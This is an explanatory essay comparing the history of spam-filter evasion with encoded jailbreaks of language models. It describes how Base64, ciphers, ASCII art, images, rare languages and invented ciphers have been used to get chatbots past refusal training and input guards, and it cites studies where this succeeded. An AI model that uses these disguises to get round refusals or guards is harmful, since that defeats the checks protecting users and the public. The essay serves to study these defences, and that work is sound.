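# What the history of spam filtering predicts about encoded jailbreaks of language models

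## Spam filters, refusal training and encoded text

An encoded jailbreak is a request that uses a code or some other disguise to get an AI chatbot to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue what a user types. Since 2023, researchers have got these models to answer harmful requests written in Base64 (a standard way of representing computer data in ordinary characters), ciphers, pictures made of typed characters, and languages that rarely appear in training data.

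Email had a similar problem in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when spam filters relied heavily on the words in a message. Spammers misspelled those words, broke them up with punctuation or put them into images, and recipients could still read them. That contest has lasted nearly thirty years, compared with less than four for the one over chatbots. Whether spam filtering is a guide to what will happen with chatbots depends on how similar a filter is to a refusal and on what a disguised message has to preserve.

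### What a spam filter decides

A spam filter is a program that decides whether an email is unwanted before the recipient sees it. Cormack's survey *Email Spam Filtering* (2008) describes the usual arrangement, in which the filter takes messages one at a time and sends each either to the inbox or to a quarantine folder that the user rarely or never opens. Many filters compute a score for how likely a message is to be spam and compare it with a threshold that somebody has to choose.

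The filter can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a legitimate message that it blocks, and a false negative is a piece of spam that it lets through. Each has a rate:

- false positive rate = legitimate messages blocked ÷ all legitimate messages
- false negative rate = spam messages let through ÷ all spam messages

Raising the threshold for blocking lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. Either rate alone is not very informative, since a filter that blocks everything has a false negative rate of zero.

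The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. Fawcett (2004) pointed out in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that a missed spam message causes slight irritation. But a blocked legitimate message may have been important, and if the server deletes it, nobody finds out. Fawcett also reports that the technology chief of Brightmail, a filtering company, thought blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of filtering, because users then have to read their spam folders again.

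Suppose that blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as delivering a spam, and that a filter assigns a message probability *p* of being spam. The expected loss is λ(1 − *p*) from blocking the message and *p* from delivering it, so blocking gives the smaller loss only when *p* > λ/(1 + λ). *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) set the threshold at 99.9 percent, which corresponds to a λ of 999. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* (2000) used the same λ for systems that delete blocked mail, and found that a filter of this type was not viable at that setting. The filter made a clear positive contribution when λ was 1 or 9, values meant for systems with a safeguard such as a second address for the sender to try. A filter's usefulness can therefore depend as much on what happens to blocked mail as on how well it detects spam.

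People also make mistakes when they sort mail. Cormack cites a researcher who carefully sorted the same 1,900 messages twice and classified three of them differently the second time. He also cites a study in which Hotmail users misjudged about 3 percent of their own mail.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model learns to refuse requests during training, and no separate component does the refusing. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, from which it learns languages, facts and a fair number of codes. They then train it further on examples of how an assistant should reply, including safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form of safety training, in which developers train the model on harmful requests paired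 with refusals.

The mathematics is the same as for any other lesson. Take a request *x* and a desired reply made up of tokens (words or fragments of words) *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Training adjusts the model to shrink

−[log π(*y*₁ | *x*) + log π(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …],

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token in view of everything before it. After enough examples, the opening words of a refusal become the likely continuation of a harmful request. It does not take many. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5 percent of the training examples, and that was often enough for safe replies to about 95 percent of toxic prompts.

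The formula has no term for harm, so the model has to infer from the examples what the refused requests have in common, and it can pick the wrong feature. Xue and colleagues trace false positives in chatbots to this mistake. Harmful training requests also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to associate those phrases with refusing, so it refuses innocent requests that contain them. Presumably the model can also make the opposite error and answer a harmful request that lacks the familiar cues, and an encoded request has hardly any of them.

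Large developers add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and a grader scores them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. The company used to train its models to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In one example, o3, a model trained this way, received two questions about igniting fireworks that asked for exactly the same information. It answered the one that read like a technical exercise and refused the one that sounded more like a plan. For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the grading from the user's intent to the content of the reply, so in principle the phrasing of the question should matter less. The score is helpfulness times safety, each between 0 and 1, so a seriously unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is.

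Wording still matters a great deal in at least some recent models. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests and wrote each at three levels of bluntness, keeping the aim the same and using no encoding. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, answered 12 of them in the bluntest wording and 340 in the most indirect. Since refusal can fail on readable English, a high success rate for a cipher does not by itself prove that the cipher caused the model to answer.

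### Guards, and how researchers count successes

Because refusal is unreliable, many companies add a guard, a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs or outputs. The guard is the part of a chatbot most like a spam filter, with a score, a threshold and false positives. Karne set the threshold of every guard in the study so that it flagged 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary user prompts.

To a user, a guard's block and a model's refusal look much the same. When a guard on the input blocks a request, the user gets a stock message instead of a reply, and the model never receives the request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, told the two apart by counting the stock messages. They placed WildGuard, a publicly available text guard, in front of two open models and sent harmful requests rewritten as computer code or formal logic, 100 for each pairing of model and disguise.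 The guard blocked 28 to 30 of each hundred, and the models refused another 34 to 44. When the researchers gave the guard the plain request behind the disguise, which no real defender has, it blocked 98, so most of its misses were due to the disguise.

A guard also adds less than its catch rate suggests if it mainly catches requests the model would have refused anyway. Karne found this pattern in all four text guards tested. On the most indirect wordings, the guards flagged requests the model refused more often than those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Guards can still make a large difference. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Claude from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Their successor, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes in full, refused 0.05 percent of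 harmless queries during a month of live traffic.

Figures such as the 86 percent are attack success rates. A jailbreak is an input built to make a safety-trained model do what its training taught it to refuse, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. Researchers can count answers in different ways. Karne draws eight replies to each request and counts it as answered if at least one complies, which can only raise the rate compared with a single try. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sort outcomes into refusals, on-topic responses, and unclear cases in which the model misunderstood the prompt or wandered off the subject. Unclear cases need attention when requests are encoded, because a model that garbles a cipher and replies with nonsense has neither refused nor helped.

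### Five kinds of encoding

An encoding is any rewriting of a text that the intended reader can undo. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) puts most encodings used in jailbreaks into one family, "Encoding & Obfuscation", and divides it by technique. Sorting them by what the reader must do to recover the text is more useful for comparison with spam. This gives five kinds, which the sentence "The cat sat on the mat." can illustrate.

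People can read past surface changes to letters, such as misspellings, stray punctuation inside words and look-alike characters, with almost no effort. In "The cаt sаt on the mаt." each *a* is a Cyrillic letter. On most screens the sentence looks the same as it would with Latin letters, but a computer stores the Latin letter as 97 and the Cyrillic one as 1072, so a program searching for "cat" finds no match.

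Standard reversible codes follow a fixed public rule, so anyone who recognises the rule can decode the text. Base64 splits the stored bits of a text into groups of six and writes each group as one of 64 printable characters, which turns "The cat sat on the mat." into `VGhlIGNhdCBzYXQgb24gdGhlIG1hdC4=`. Software commonly uses it to send files through channels that only carry text. A letter-shift cipher moves every letter a set number of places along the alphabet, and a shift of three turns the same sentence into "Wkh fdw vdw rq wkh pdw."

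Text can also be drawn as a picture, either as a real image or out of typed characters, a form known as ASCII art:

```
 ###    ###   #####
#      #   #    #
#      #####    #
#      #   #    #
 ###   #   #    #
```

When number signs and spaces are arranged to form the word "CAT", a person sees the word at once, but a program that reads the characters in order finds only number signs and spaces. A filter that accepts only text, such as WildGuard, cannot read an image's contents at all. Zhang and colleagues found that WildGuard blocked all 100 plainly worded harmful requests when they were sent as typed text, but none of the same 100 when they were sent as images. It also blocked no harmless images.

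A language counts as an encoding here when it is low-resource, meaning it is rare in a model's training data and even rarer in its safety training. Welsh speakers can read "Eisteddodd y gath ar y mat" ("The cat sat on the mat") without decoding anything.

The last kind is a cipher that the writer invents and teaches to the model within the prompt. The writer explains the rule or shows examples, then writes in the cipher. A developer cannot have trained the model on that cipher beforehand, and a tool that handles only standard codes cannot undo it.

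Paraphrase is not among the five because its reader has no original wording to recover, though Giarrusso and colleagues include it in their family of encoding and obfuscation techniques. In their study, 48 students tried to jailbreak Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Techniques from this family succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations (9.4 percent), the lowest rate of the seven families tested and not far above the 6.4 percent for requests with no technique. The rate may be low because a small model can't read many codes, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

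### Writer, checker and reader

Both contests involve a writer who disguises text, a checker that decides whether to let it through, and a reader who must still understand it. The writer can therefore disguise the text only so far. Spam has to carry what Cormack calls a payload, such as a product name or a web link, and somebody has to act on it. Sending is so cheap that a mailing can be profitable with one response in ten thousand or fewer, but a message that nobody can read earns nothing.

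In email, a program checks the message and a person reads it, drawing on a lifetime of experience with bad spelling and odd lettering. In a chatbot, the same model decodes the request and is supposed to refuse it if it is harmful, which could favour either the attacker or the defender. Adding a guard restores a separate checker and makes the arrangement more like email.

A language model may understand a disguised request and still not refuse it. Wei and colleagues showed that Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, refused a question about cutting down a stop sign in English but answered the same question in Base64. They call this failure mismatched generalization because the model's abilities extended to inputs that its safety training did not cover. One such case could be an accident of an early model, so it leaves open whether refusal generally fails on disguised text, as early content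 filters did, and if so, whether jailbreaks will follow the rest of the history of spam.

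## 1997–2004: Word-based spam filters and disguised words

The first spam filters were lists of rules, often written by the people who received the spam. Brian Hayes's 2007 American Scientist column, *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?*, gives the example of a rule that rejects any message with "Free softwares!!" in the subject line. The rule works until the next mailing offers "Cheap softwares!!", and then somebody has to write another one.

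In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2002) reports that looking for the single word "click" would catch 79.7 percent of the spam in his collection, with 1.2 percent false positives. He spent about six months on rules of this sort, but found the last few percent of spam very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

Rules also went out of date. SpamAssassin, a free filter that adds up scores from its rules, had 655 rules in its October 2002 release. By the July 2003 release, its developers had dropped 347 of them and written 283 new ones, according to *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010).

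### A filter trained once

Around 1997, researchers at Microsoft began working on spam filters that learn from examples. Sahami and colleagues trained one on 2,593 messages that one user had received over a year, and tested it on the 222 that arrived the following week. It used the 500 features, mostly words and phrases, that best separated spam from legitimate mail. The filter caught 36 of the week's 45 spam messages. It also blocked three legitimate messages, two of which were news stories and one a piece of spam that somebody had forwarded.

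Microsoft trained the first filter it shipped on mail that 20 users had collected and sorted by hand, then left the filter unchanged for many months. Words such as "sex", "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time. A filter of this kind relies on future mail using words in about the same proportions as the training mail. That was roughly true while few people had filters, since spammers had little reason to change their wording. As filters spread, spammers learned which words to avoid and which innocent ones to add.

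### Graham's method

Graham's 2002 essay made learned filters popular, partly because the method was simple enough for any programmer to copy. The method starts with two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail.

1. Split every message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include server names, pieces of web addresses and formatting codes. Count how often each token occurs in each collection.
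2. Give each token a spam probability. If it occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate ones, then *p* = (*b*/*B*) ÷ (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*), with neither fraction allowed above 1. Doubling *g* makes false positives less likely. Limit *p* to the range from 0.01 to 0.99.
3. Treat a token as unseen until 2*g* + *b* reaches 5, and give every unseen token a probability of 0.4. Graham arrived at that number by trial and error, reasoning that spam words tend to be familiar, so a new word is probably fairly innocent.
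4. When a message arrives, pick the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5, and combine them as P = Πp / (Πp + Π(1 − p)), where Π means "multiply together". If P is above 0.9, the message is spam.

The formula worked well even though it treats tokens as independent evidence, which they are not, and assumes that spam and legitimate mail are equally common. It also found signs of spam that no rule writer had thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which was as good a sign as any pornographic word.

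Graham at first reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) gives figures for an improved version, which missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages in one month and had by then wrongly blocked 5 of about 7,740 legitimate ones in total. A similar filter from 1998, by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin, had caught 92 percent of spam with 1.16 percent false positives. Graham attributed the difference partly to their small training set of 626 messages, but mostly to their ignoring the headers, the lines at the top of an email that record where it came from. All of Graham's figures come from a filter trained and tested on one person's mail, so they show what the method could do under good conditions.

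### What a disguise does to the score

*The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) catalogues the disguises that spammers were using by the time Graham published these results. Some spammers put spaces between letters or replaced letters with digits ("M0RTG4GE"). Others inserted an HTML comment, a note in a page's code that the mail program does not display, so that the filter read `milli<!-- xe64 -->onaire` where the recipient saw "millionaire". John Graham-Cumming had already programmed his free filter, POPFile, to rejoin many of these words, which a filter that only counts tokens does not do.

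Take a message with four tokens that matter. Two are spam words with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, the figures Graham gives for "sex" and "sexy". The other two are innocent words at 0.2 each. Then

- Πp = 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.038412
- Π(1 − p) = 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.000192

and P = 0.038412 ÷ 0.038604, or 99.5 percent. The filter blocks the message.

If the spammer misspells both spam words in ways that are new to the filter, each counts as an unseen token with a spam probability of 0.4. The same calculation then gives the message a 2.7 percent probability of being spam, so it goes to the inbox. Disguising only the stronger word would be enough, because it lowers the message's probability to 57 percent.

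Recipients then mark copies of the message as spam, and the filter retrains. The misspellings occur only in spam, so once each has appeared five times, its spam probability goes directly from 0.4 to the maximum of 0.99.

| Message | First spam word | Second spam word | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spelling | 0.97 | 0.99 | 99.5% | blocked |
| Disguised, not yet learned | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.7% | delivered |
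| Disguised, after retraining | 0.99 | 0.99 | 99.8% | blocked |

The last score is higher than the first. A disguise works until the filter has learned it, and then counts against the sender, because ordinary correspondents sometimes write the plain word but almost never write the disguised one.

Graham's own filter also treated a misspelling as stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reports a spam probability of 0.9848 for "Viagra" and 0.9998 for "V1agra", about a 77-fold difference in odds. He warned that the gap would be narrower for most people, since much of his legitimate mail was about spam and mentioned the drug by name. But he called attempts to conceal bad words "a complete failure" so far, because to get past the filter, a spammer would have to be the first to use nearly every misspelling in the message. In *On Attacking Statistical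 Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu list Base64 and other standard codes among the disguises spammers had tried, along with split words and swapped letters. They observe that most of what these methods leave in a message occurs only in spam.

### Retraining on users' reports

All of this depends on someone marking the spam that the filter missed. Graham proposed giving every user two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that each person's filter would learn from that person's decisions. This was appealing partly because a personal filter could be more accurate. Graham received a lot of mail containing "Lisp", the name of a programming language, and no spam that did, so including the word almost guaranteed that a message would get through.

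Separate filters would also make spammers' testing much slower. A company was already offering to run a mailing through SpamAssassin and tell the sender whether it would get through. If every recipient had a different filter, a spammer would have to send a test mailing after each change.

Hotmail, Microsoft's web mail service, collected training data on a much larger scale. *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale*, by Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite, describes Hotmail's Feedback Loop, in which more than 100,000 randomly selected users volunteered to label messages. Every day the system picked one message at random from each volunteer's incoming mail and asked the volunteer whether it was good or spam. Between April and June 2003 this produced more than two million labelled messages.

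Choosing the messages at random avoided a bias in complaints, because people seemed most likely to report the spam that offended them most. It also supplied labelled good mail, which people have no reason to complain about. A learned filter needs examples of both spam and good mail. Graham's formula gives a token that occurs only in spam a spam probability of 0.99, so without good mail to compare with, every word would get that score.

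Microsoft's researchers found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. Spammers adapted to some techniques within a week of their launch at Hotmail, although those techniques had worked well on years of stored mail. The system could keep up because recipients did not want the disguised messages and were willing to report them, which supplied fresh labels. Someone who disguises a request to get a harmful answer from a chatbot has no such reason to report the answer.

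### One trick that died and one that grew

The Hotmail data also show how the use of particular disguises changed. One disguise used HTML character codes, which represent letters as numbers. A spammer could write "free" as `fr&#101;e`, and the recipient's mail program would display it normally. In 2003 this trick appeared in 5 percent of the spam sent to Hotmail. Microsoft and others began detecting it, and by 2004 it was down to zero.

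Spam that split words with comments or other HTML tags rose from 7 percent of Hotmail's spam in 2003 to 15 percent in 2004.

Writing letters as numeric codes and splitting words both hid words from a filter that read the raw HTML, but the numeric codes were easier to detect. Legitimate senders rarely had a reason to write an ordinary "e" as a number, so a filter could treat any such code as a sign of spam without working out which word it was in. Spammers could split a word in many ways, and no single test caught them all. To find out what the recipient would see, a filter had to process the HTML as a mail program does, which took too much computing for a server handling everybody's mail.

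The category could therefore grow while individual methods within it declined. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, examined 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected in decoy accounts from July 2003 to April 2004. The use of HTML comments fell over those months. Meanwhile, spammers had started to break up words with invisible, zero-width images. Sophos and Hotmail drew on different mail, so their figures do not fit together exactly, but they are consistent with spammers moving from one way of splitting words to the next.

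Spammers were also putting more work into each message. Geoff Hulten of Microsoft said in a 2004 talk that the average spam message at Hotmail used 1.73 tricks, up from 1.33 about a year earlier, according to an attendee's notes hosted by Apache (2004).

Over a longer period, detection usually reduced a trick's popularity. Guerra and colleagues ran six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages and compared how common each trick was before and after a release that could detect it. Most tricks became rarer, but a few held steady or spread. The use of illegal characters in subject lines, for example, fell at first and then rose. SpamAssassin did not necessarily cause every decline. Disguises based on HTML were already declining at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin's first rules against them appeared in June 2004, and other filters may have detected them earlier.

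### How many ways to spell "Viagra"

If every misspelling has to be learned, it matters how many there are. Rob Cockerham, who runs a humorous website, worked out that there are 600,426,974,379,824,381,952 ways to spell "Viagra". He first counted the characters that could stand in for each letter, such as twelve for the *I*, and multiplied:

3 × 12 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 17 = 62,424

He then allowed any of 192 printable characters in each of the seven positions before, between and after the letters, which multiplied the total by 192⁷.

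Hayes did not find the larger number credible. Most substitutions leave a word that people can still read, but inserting arbitrary characters soon produces strings that no person or program could recognise. Allowing only spaces and punctuation to be inserted would make the total far smaller. But Cockerham had left out some readable variants, such as doubled letters. Hayes settled on "at least a million" as a safe estimate.

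Even a million misspellings are far too many to list by hand. One SpamAssassin rule that Guerra and colleagues quote covers four: "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra" and "Viaegra".

Spammers used far fewer spellings than were possible. Hayes read about 10,000 spam messages and found 113 spellings of "Viagra", then searched for them in all 88,324 spam messages he had received over three years. "V1agra" appeared more than 400 times. Spammers tended to send a spelling repeatedly for a few months and then stop using it for a while, and the most common versions were the plain ones. Hayes's sample was one person's mail, and he excluded words split with HTML. Still, a learned filter needs this kind of repetition, because it lets the filter learn the hundred or so spellings that people send without knowing the million possible ones in advance.

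A program that generated a new spelling for every message would get around this, because no spelling would appear often enough to count. Hayes pointed out that such a program is easy to write, but he found only slight signs of one. His own filter sent nearly all the Viagra messages to the junk folder however they spelled the word, possibly because of other tokens in the messages. If the disguised message in the worked example had also contained two undisguised tokens at 0.99, perhaps a web address and a mail server name from earlier spam, it would have scored 99.6 percent with both misspellings still unseen.

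### Adding innocent words, or dropping the sales talk

Spammers could also leave the bad words alone and add good ones. Wittel and Wu took a very short message that two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, both recognised as spam, and added random words to it, making 1,000 versions for each number of added words. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes classed 943 of the 1,000 as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. After training on the original spam, it still classed 735 as legitimate. CRM114, which takes account of sequences of words, caught every version. Wittel and Wu did not test training SpamBayes on the padded messages, so the experiment does not show that retraining would fail. But ordinary words give a filter less to learn from than misspellings do.

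Some spammers stopped disguising their messages. About 80 percent of the spam in the Sophos collection used some trick, but the share with none was rising. Graham-Cumming thought some senders had realised the tricks made their mail easier to spot. Other spammers were starting to put the whole pitch in an image.

In 2003, Graham had the most trouble with messages that consisted of a neutral sentence or two and a link to a website carrying the advertisement. They contained no disguised words. They made up most of the 0.3 percent of spam that his filter missed, though it still caught nearly all messages of this kind, and he thought most current spam could be identified from the headers alone. Spammers who used this method also lost customers because readers had to click the link to see the advertisement.

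## 2004–2008: ASCII art, image spam and the cost of decoding

By 2005, some spammers no longer sent their advertisements as readable text. *Spammers now using ASCII Art* (Freitag, 2005) reproduces a message from that April that spells "Xanax" in large letters built out of small ones. The small letters are random, so a filter that splits the message into tokens finds strings such as "jkmmsg" and "lqwnlhme". SpamAssassin gave one of these messages a score of 3.0, below the 5.0 at which Freitag's server blocked mail. Under Graham's formula, strings that were new to the filter would have made the message look slightly more innocent.

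A filter could still learn to recognise ASCII art that spammers reused. Meyer (2005), in *Evading bayesian spam filtering?*, reports that SpamBayes gave one such message a spam score of 0.998, almost certainly because it had already trained on a very similar one. More often, SpamBayes classified such messages as unsure. Meyer told the filter's other developers that some filters tried to work in "eye space", processing a message as the user would see it, but SpamBayes hardly did this. Nearly twenty years later, researchers tried using ASCII art to jailbreak chatbots.

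### The rise of image spam

Image spam, in which the advertisement was a real picture, was easier for people to read than a drawing made of letters. Spammers often added harmless or random text to mislead the filter. Image spam was the first entry in Graham-Cumming's catalogue in January 2003, but few spammers used it for the next two years. *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) cites figures from IronPort, an email security company, that put image spam at 1 percent of all spam in June 2005 and 16 percent in June 2006.

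Most figures for image spam come from companies that sold filters, which had an interest in making the problem look serious and each counted different mail. But Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, found a similar rise in two other collections. In their own mailboxes, the share of spam with attached images rose from 4 percent in 2004–2005 to 25 percent between April and August 2006. In a public archive of spam donated by users, it rose from 9 percent in 2005 to 17 percent in the first half of 2006.

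Filter makers began with signatures, which are short codes calculated from files. A filter blocked any attachment whose signature matched that of a known spam image. This took very little computing, but changing a few pixels changed the signature. Spammers soon had tools that slightly altered a colour or a border in every copy, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Image Attachments for Spam Decline* (2007).

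Early in 2006, developers announced plug-ins that used optical character recognition (OCR) to let SpamAssassin read the text in images. Spammers responded by drawing random lines across the words, speckling the background, or cutting the picture into pieces that the mail program put back together. In August 2006 they began using animations that flashed frames of random noise and then held the advertisement on the screen. A filter could find the advertisement by picking the frame displayed longest. Spammers then split the advertisement's pixels between two transparent frames, neither legible alone, so developers changed a plug-in to merge the frames before reading them.

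Spammers also tried fonts that OCR software could not read, but soon gave them up. Graham-Cumming assumed that the advertisements had failed because people could hardly read them either.

### What OCR added

Researchers at Microsoft thought OCR was too slow for mail servers, and probably too inaccurate against someone trying to defeat it. Fumera and colleagues proposed using it only on messages that faster checks could not classify. A server could also store the text of each image with its signature, so it would not need to run OCR on identical copies.

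Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, tested how easily spammers could defeat one of the plug-ins, which searched the text of an image for keywords and added 3 points to the message's score if it found one. The researchers attached artificial images to 1,779 real spam messages and distorted the text in three ways, keeping it legible to people. The plug-in recognised every undistorted image. At the strongest distortion, it recognised none of the images with randomly coloured text and backgrounds, none with lines cut through the letters, and about 66 percent of those with uneven lettering on a background of random shapes.

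SpamAssassin as a whole did much better, because its other rules looked at things like the headers and the sender's address. In its best configuration, it caught 75 to 90 percent of the messages even when the plug-in failed completely.

On spam with its original images, SpamAssassin caught 80.8 percent without OCR and 86.8 percent with it. The OCR plug-in recognised 25.3 percent of the messages, but SpamAssassin would have caught about three-quarters of those without it. Karne found a similar overlap between guards and refusals in chatbots. Biggio and colleagues tested only spam, so their results do not show how much legitimate mail the plug-in would have blocked. They expected OCR to be most useful against phishing, where a sender posing as a bank or another reputable business cannot distort the text without arousing suspicion.

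### Recovering disguised words

Filter designers faced a similar choice with misspelled text: they could decode it or look for other signs of spam. *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, by Lee and Ng, describes a 2005 program that tried to recover the original words, a process called deobfuscation, so that an ordinary filter could then classify the message. The program used a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence it cannot observe (the letters the sender had in mind) from one it can (the characters in the message).

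1. Arrange a dictionary of 45,475 words as a tree, in which words that begin alike share a branch. Each letter on the tree is a state, and there are about 111,000 states.
2. Imagine the sender moving along a branch and typing. At each step the sender can move to the next letter and type a character for it, stay at the same letter and type an extra character, or move on without typing anything. These steps account for substituted, inserted and missing characters.
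3. Give every step a probability. Branches that lead to common words are more probable. A typed character is more probable if it looks or sounds like the intended letter, so the model can cope with substitutions it has never seen.
4. Find the most probable path for the characters that arrived, and read off its letters.

If *o* is the text of the message and *x* is a path through the tree, the program looks for the *x* that maximises

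P(*x*) × P(*o* | *x*).

The first factor favours common words, and the second favours plausible disguises. The dictionary resolves "mortg3ge" to "mortgage" because "mortgege" and "mortgige" are not words.

Lee and Ng trained the model on only 160 lines of spam they had corrected by hand. On new spam, it recovered 796 of 849 disguised words (93.8 percent), and it recognised 59 of 60 spellings of "Viagra" from Cockerham's website. Some of its mistakes produced readable nonsense, such as "the cuban guarantee". It also changed ordinary words that were missing from its dictionary, turning "corvette" into "corbett".

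The main drawback of Lee and Ng's model was speed. Even a carefully optimised version processed only about 10 characters a second, until they had it drop improbable paths early, which raised the speed to 240. In *Exploiting Spammer's Tactics of Obfuscations for Better Corporate Level Spam Filtering*, Sharma and Lewis still considered this far too slow for a company's mail server. They worked for Proofpoint, which sold corporate spam filters. They put the model's accuracy at 97 percent, somewhat above Lee and Ng's own figure, and that of edit distance at 75 percent. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one word into another, and takes much less computing.

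At 240 characters a second, one computer would take ten seconds to process a message of 2,400 characters, so it could process 8,640 a day. A large service such as Hotmail could receive more than a billion spam messages a day, and processing them would have required about 116,000 computers.

Lee and Ng tested whether it is easier to recognise that a word is disguised than to work out what it says. Their classifier used four simple measurements, such as the number of words missing from the dictionary. It was right about 70 percent of the time on single lines of text, compared with 84 percent for a version of the hidden Markov model. Strange text alone was weak evidence because ordinary email also contains misspellings, odd web addresses and smileys made of punctuation.

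Sharma and Lewis had more success by looking only for disguised versions of 727 words that spammers often wanted to hide. They measured the similarity of two words as

letters in common ÷ (length of first + length of second − letters in common).

Letter order doesn't affect the score, so "mrogtgae" scores 8 ÷ (8 + 8 − 8) = 1 against "mortgage" but only 3 ÷ (8 + 6 − 3) = 0.27 against "viagra". A word that closely resembles one on the list, contains stray symbols and is not in the dictionary is probably a disguise. In Proofpoint's own test on 512,000 messages, adding this detector halved missed spam with almost no increase in false positives. The detector took little computation because people had already chosen the words it looked for.

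### Filters without words

Another approach was to stop splitting messages into words. *Fighting spam with data compression models* (Bratko, 2006) describes a filter based on file compression. Compression programs save space by giving short codes to probable characters and long codes to improbable ones, so they need a model that estimates how probable each character is. Bratko trained one such model on spam and another on legitimate mail. The filter assigns a new message to the class whose model gives its text the higher probability, and would therefore compress it further.

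The probability of a message with characters *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ is

P(*s*₁ … *s*ₙ) = Π P(*s*ᵢ | the *k* characters before *s*ᵢ).

Bratko's filter predicted each character from up to six preceding ones, and from fewer when the training mail had too few examples of the longer sequence. A filter that counts words treats "v1agra" and "v1agr@" as unrelated, but a character model trained on the first already has statistics for "v1agr", which makes up most of the second. The model treats spaces and punctuation inside a word like any other characters.

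In a 2005 public evaluation on 318,482 messages, Bratko's filter missed 3.78 percent of spam at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. CRM114 missed 3.46 percent and SpamBayes 9.10 percent. At the stricter rate of 0.01 percent, Bratko's filter missed 19.81 percent, the lowest of the seven leading entries. The evaluation gave each filter the correct label after every message, which is more feedback than real users provide.

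Character models did not need a slow decoding step, but they could be very large. They could also contain pieces of the email used to train them, which was a privacy problem for a company that trained on many people's mail. They also could not process words in a picture.

### Spam filtering as a game

While developers were working on these filters, researchers began to treat the contest itself as a mathematical problem. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled it as a game between a filter and a spammer who changes messages to get past it. They used these payoffs in their experiments:

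| Outcome | Spammer's payoff | Filter's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Spam delivered | 20 | −1 |
| Spam blocked | 0 | 1 |
| Legitimate message delivered | 0 | 1 |
| Legitimate message blocked | 0 | −10, −100 or −1,000 |

In the simplest version, each word added to a message also reduces the spammer's gain by 1, so adding more than 20 words is not worthwhile.

The filter in the game is a naive Bayes classifier, like the one Sahami and colleagues used. Each word adds log[P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | legitimate)] to a message's score, and the filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost changes that bring the score down to the threshold. If a message is 6 points over and each innocent word subtracts half a point, twelve added words get it through at a cost of 12, leaving the spammer a profit of 8. If every disguise costs more than 20, the spammer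 sends the message unchanged.

The filter can account for this. When a message *x*′ looks legitimate, the filter finds the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into *x*′ and adds up their probabilities. The sum also includes the probability of *x*′ itself if it is a spam message that the spammer would have left unchanged. The filter then uses this total in place of the usual P(*x*′ | spam).

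Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. With the smallest penalty for false positives, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. Once the spammer could add words, it missed all 481. The filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the one that anticipated the spammer missed 164.

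These results depend on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, and the spammer knows the filter's probabilities exactly but does not realise that the filter is anticipating the changes. The researchers also ran repeated rounds in which the spammer learned from the filter's latest decisions. In the word-adding version, the two sides never reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them. After that they no longer indicated spam, and the spammer used them again. The spammers in Hayes's collection rotated their spellings of "Viagra" in a similar way.

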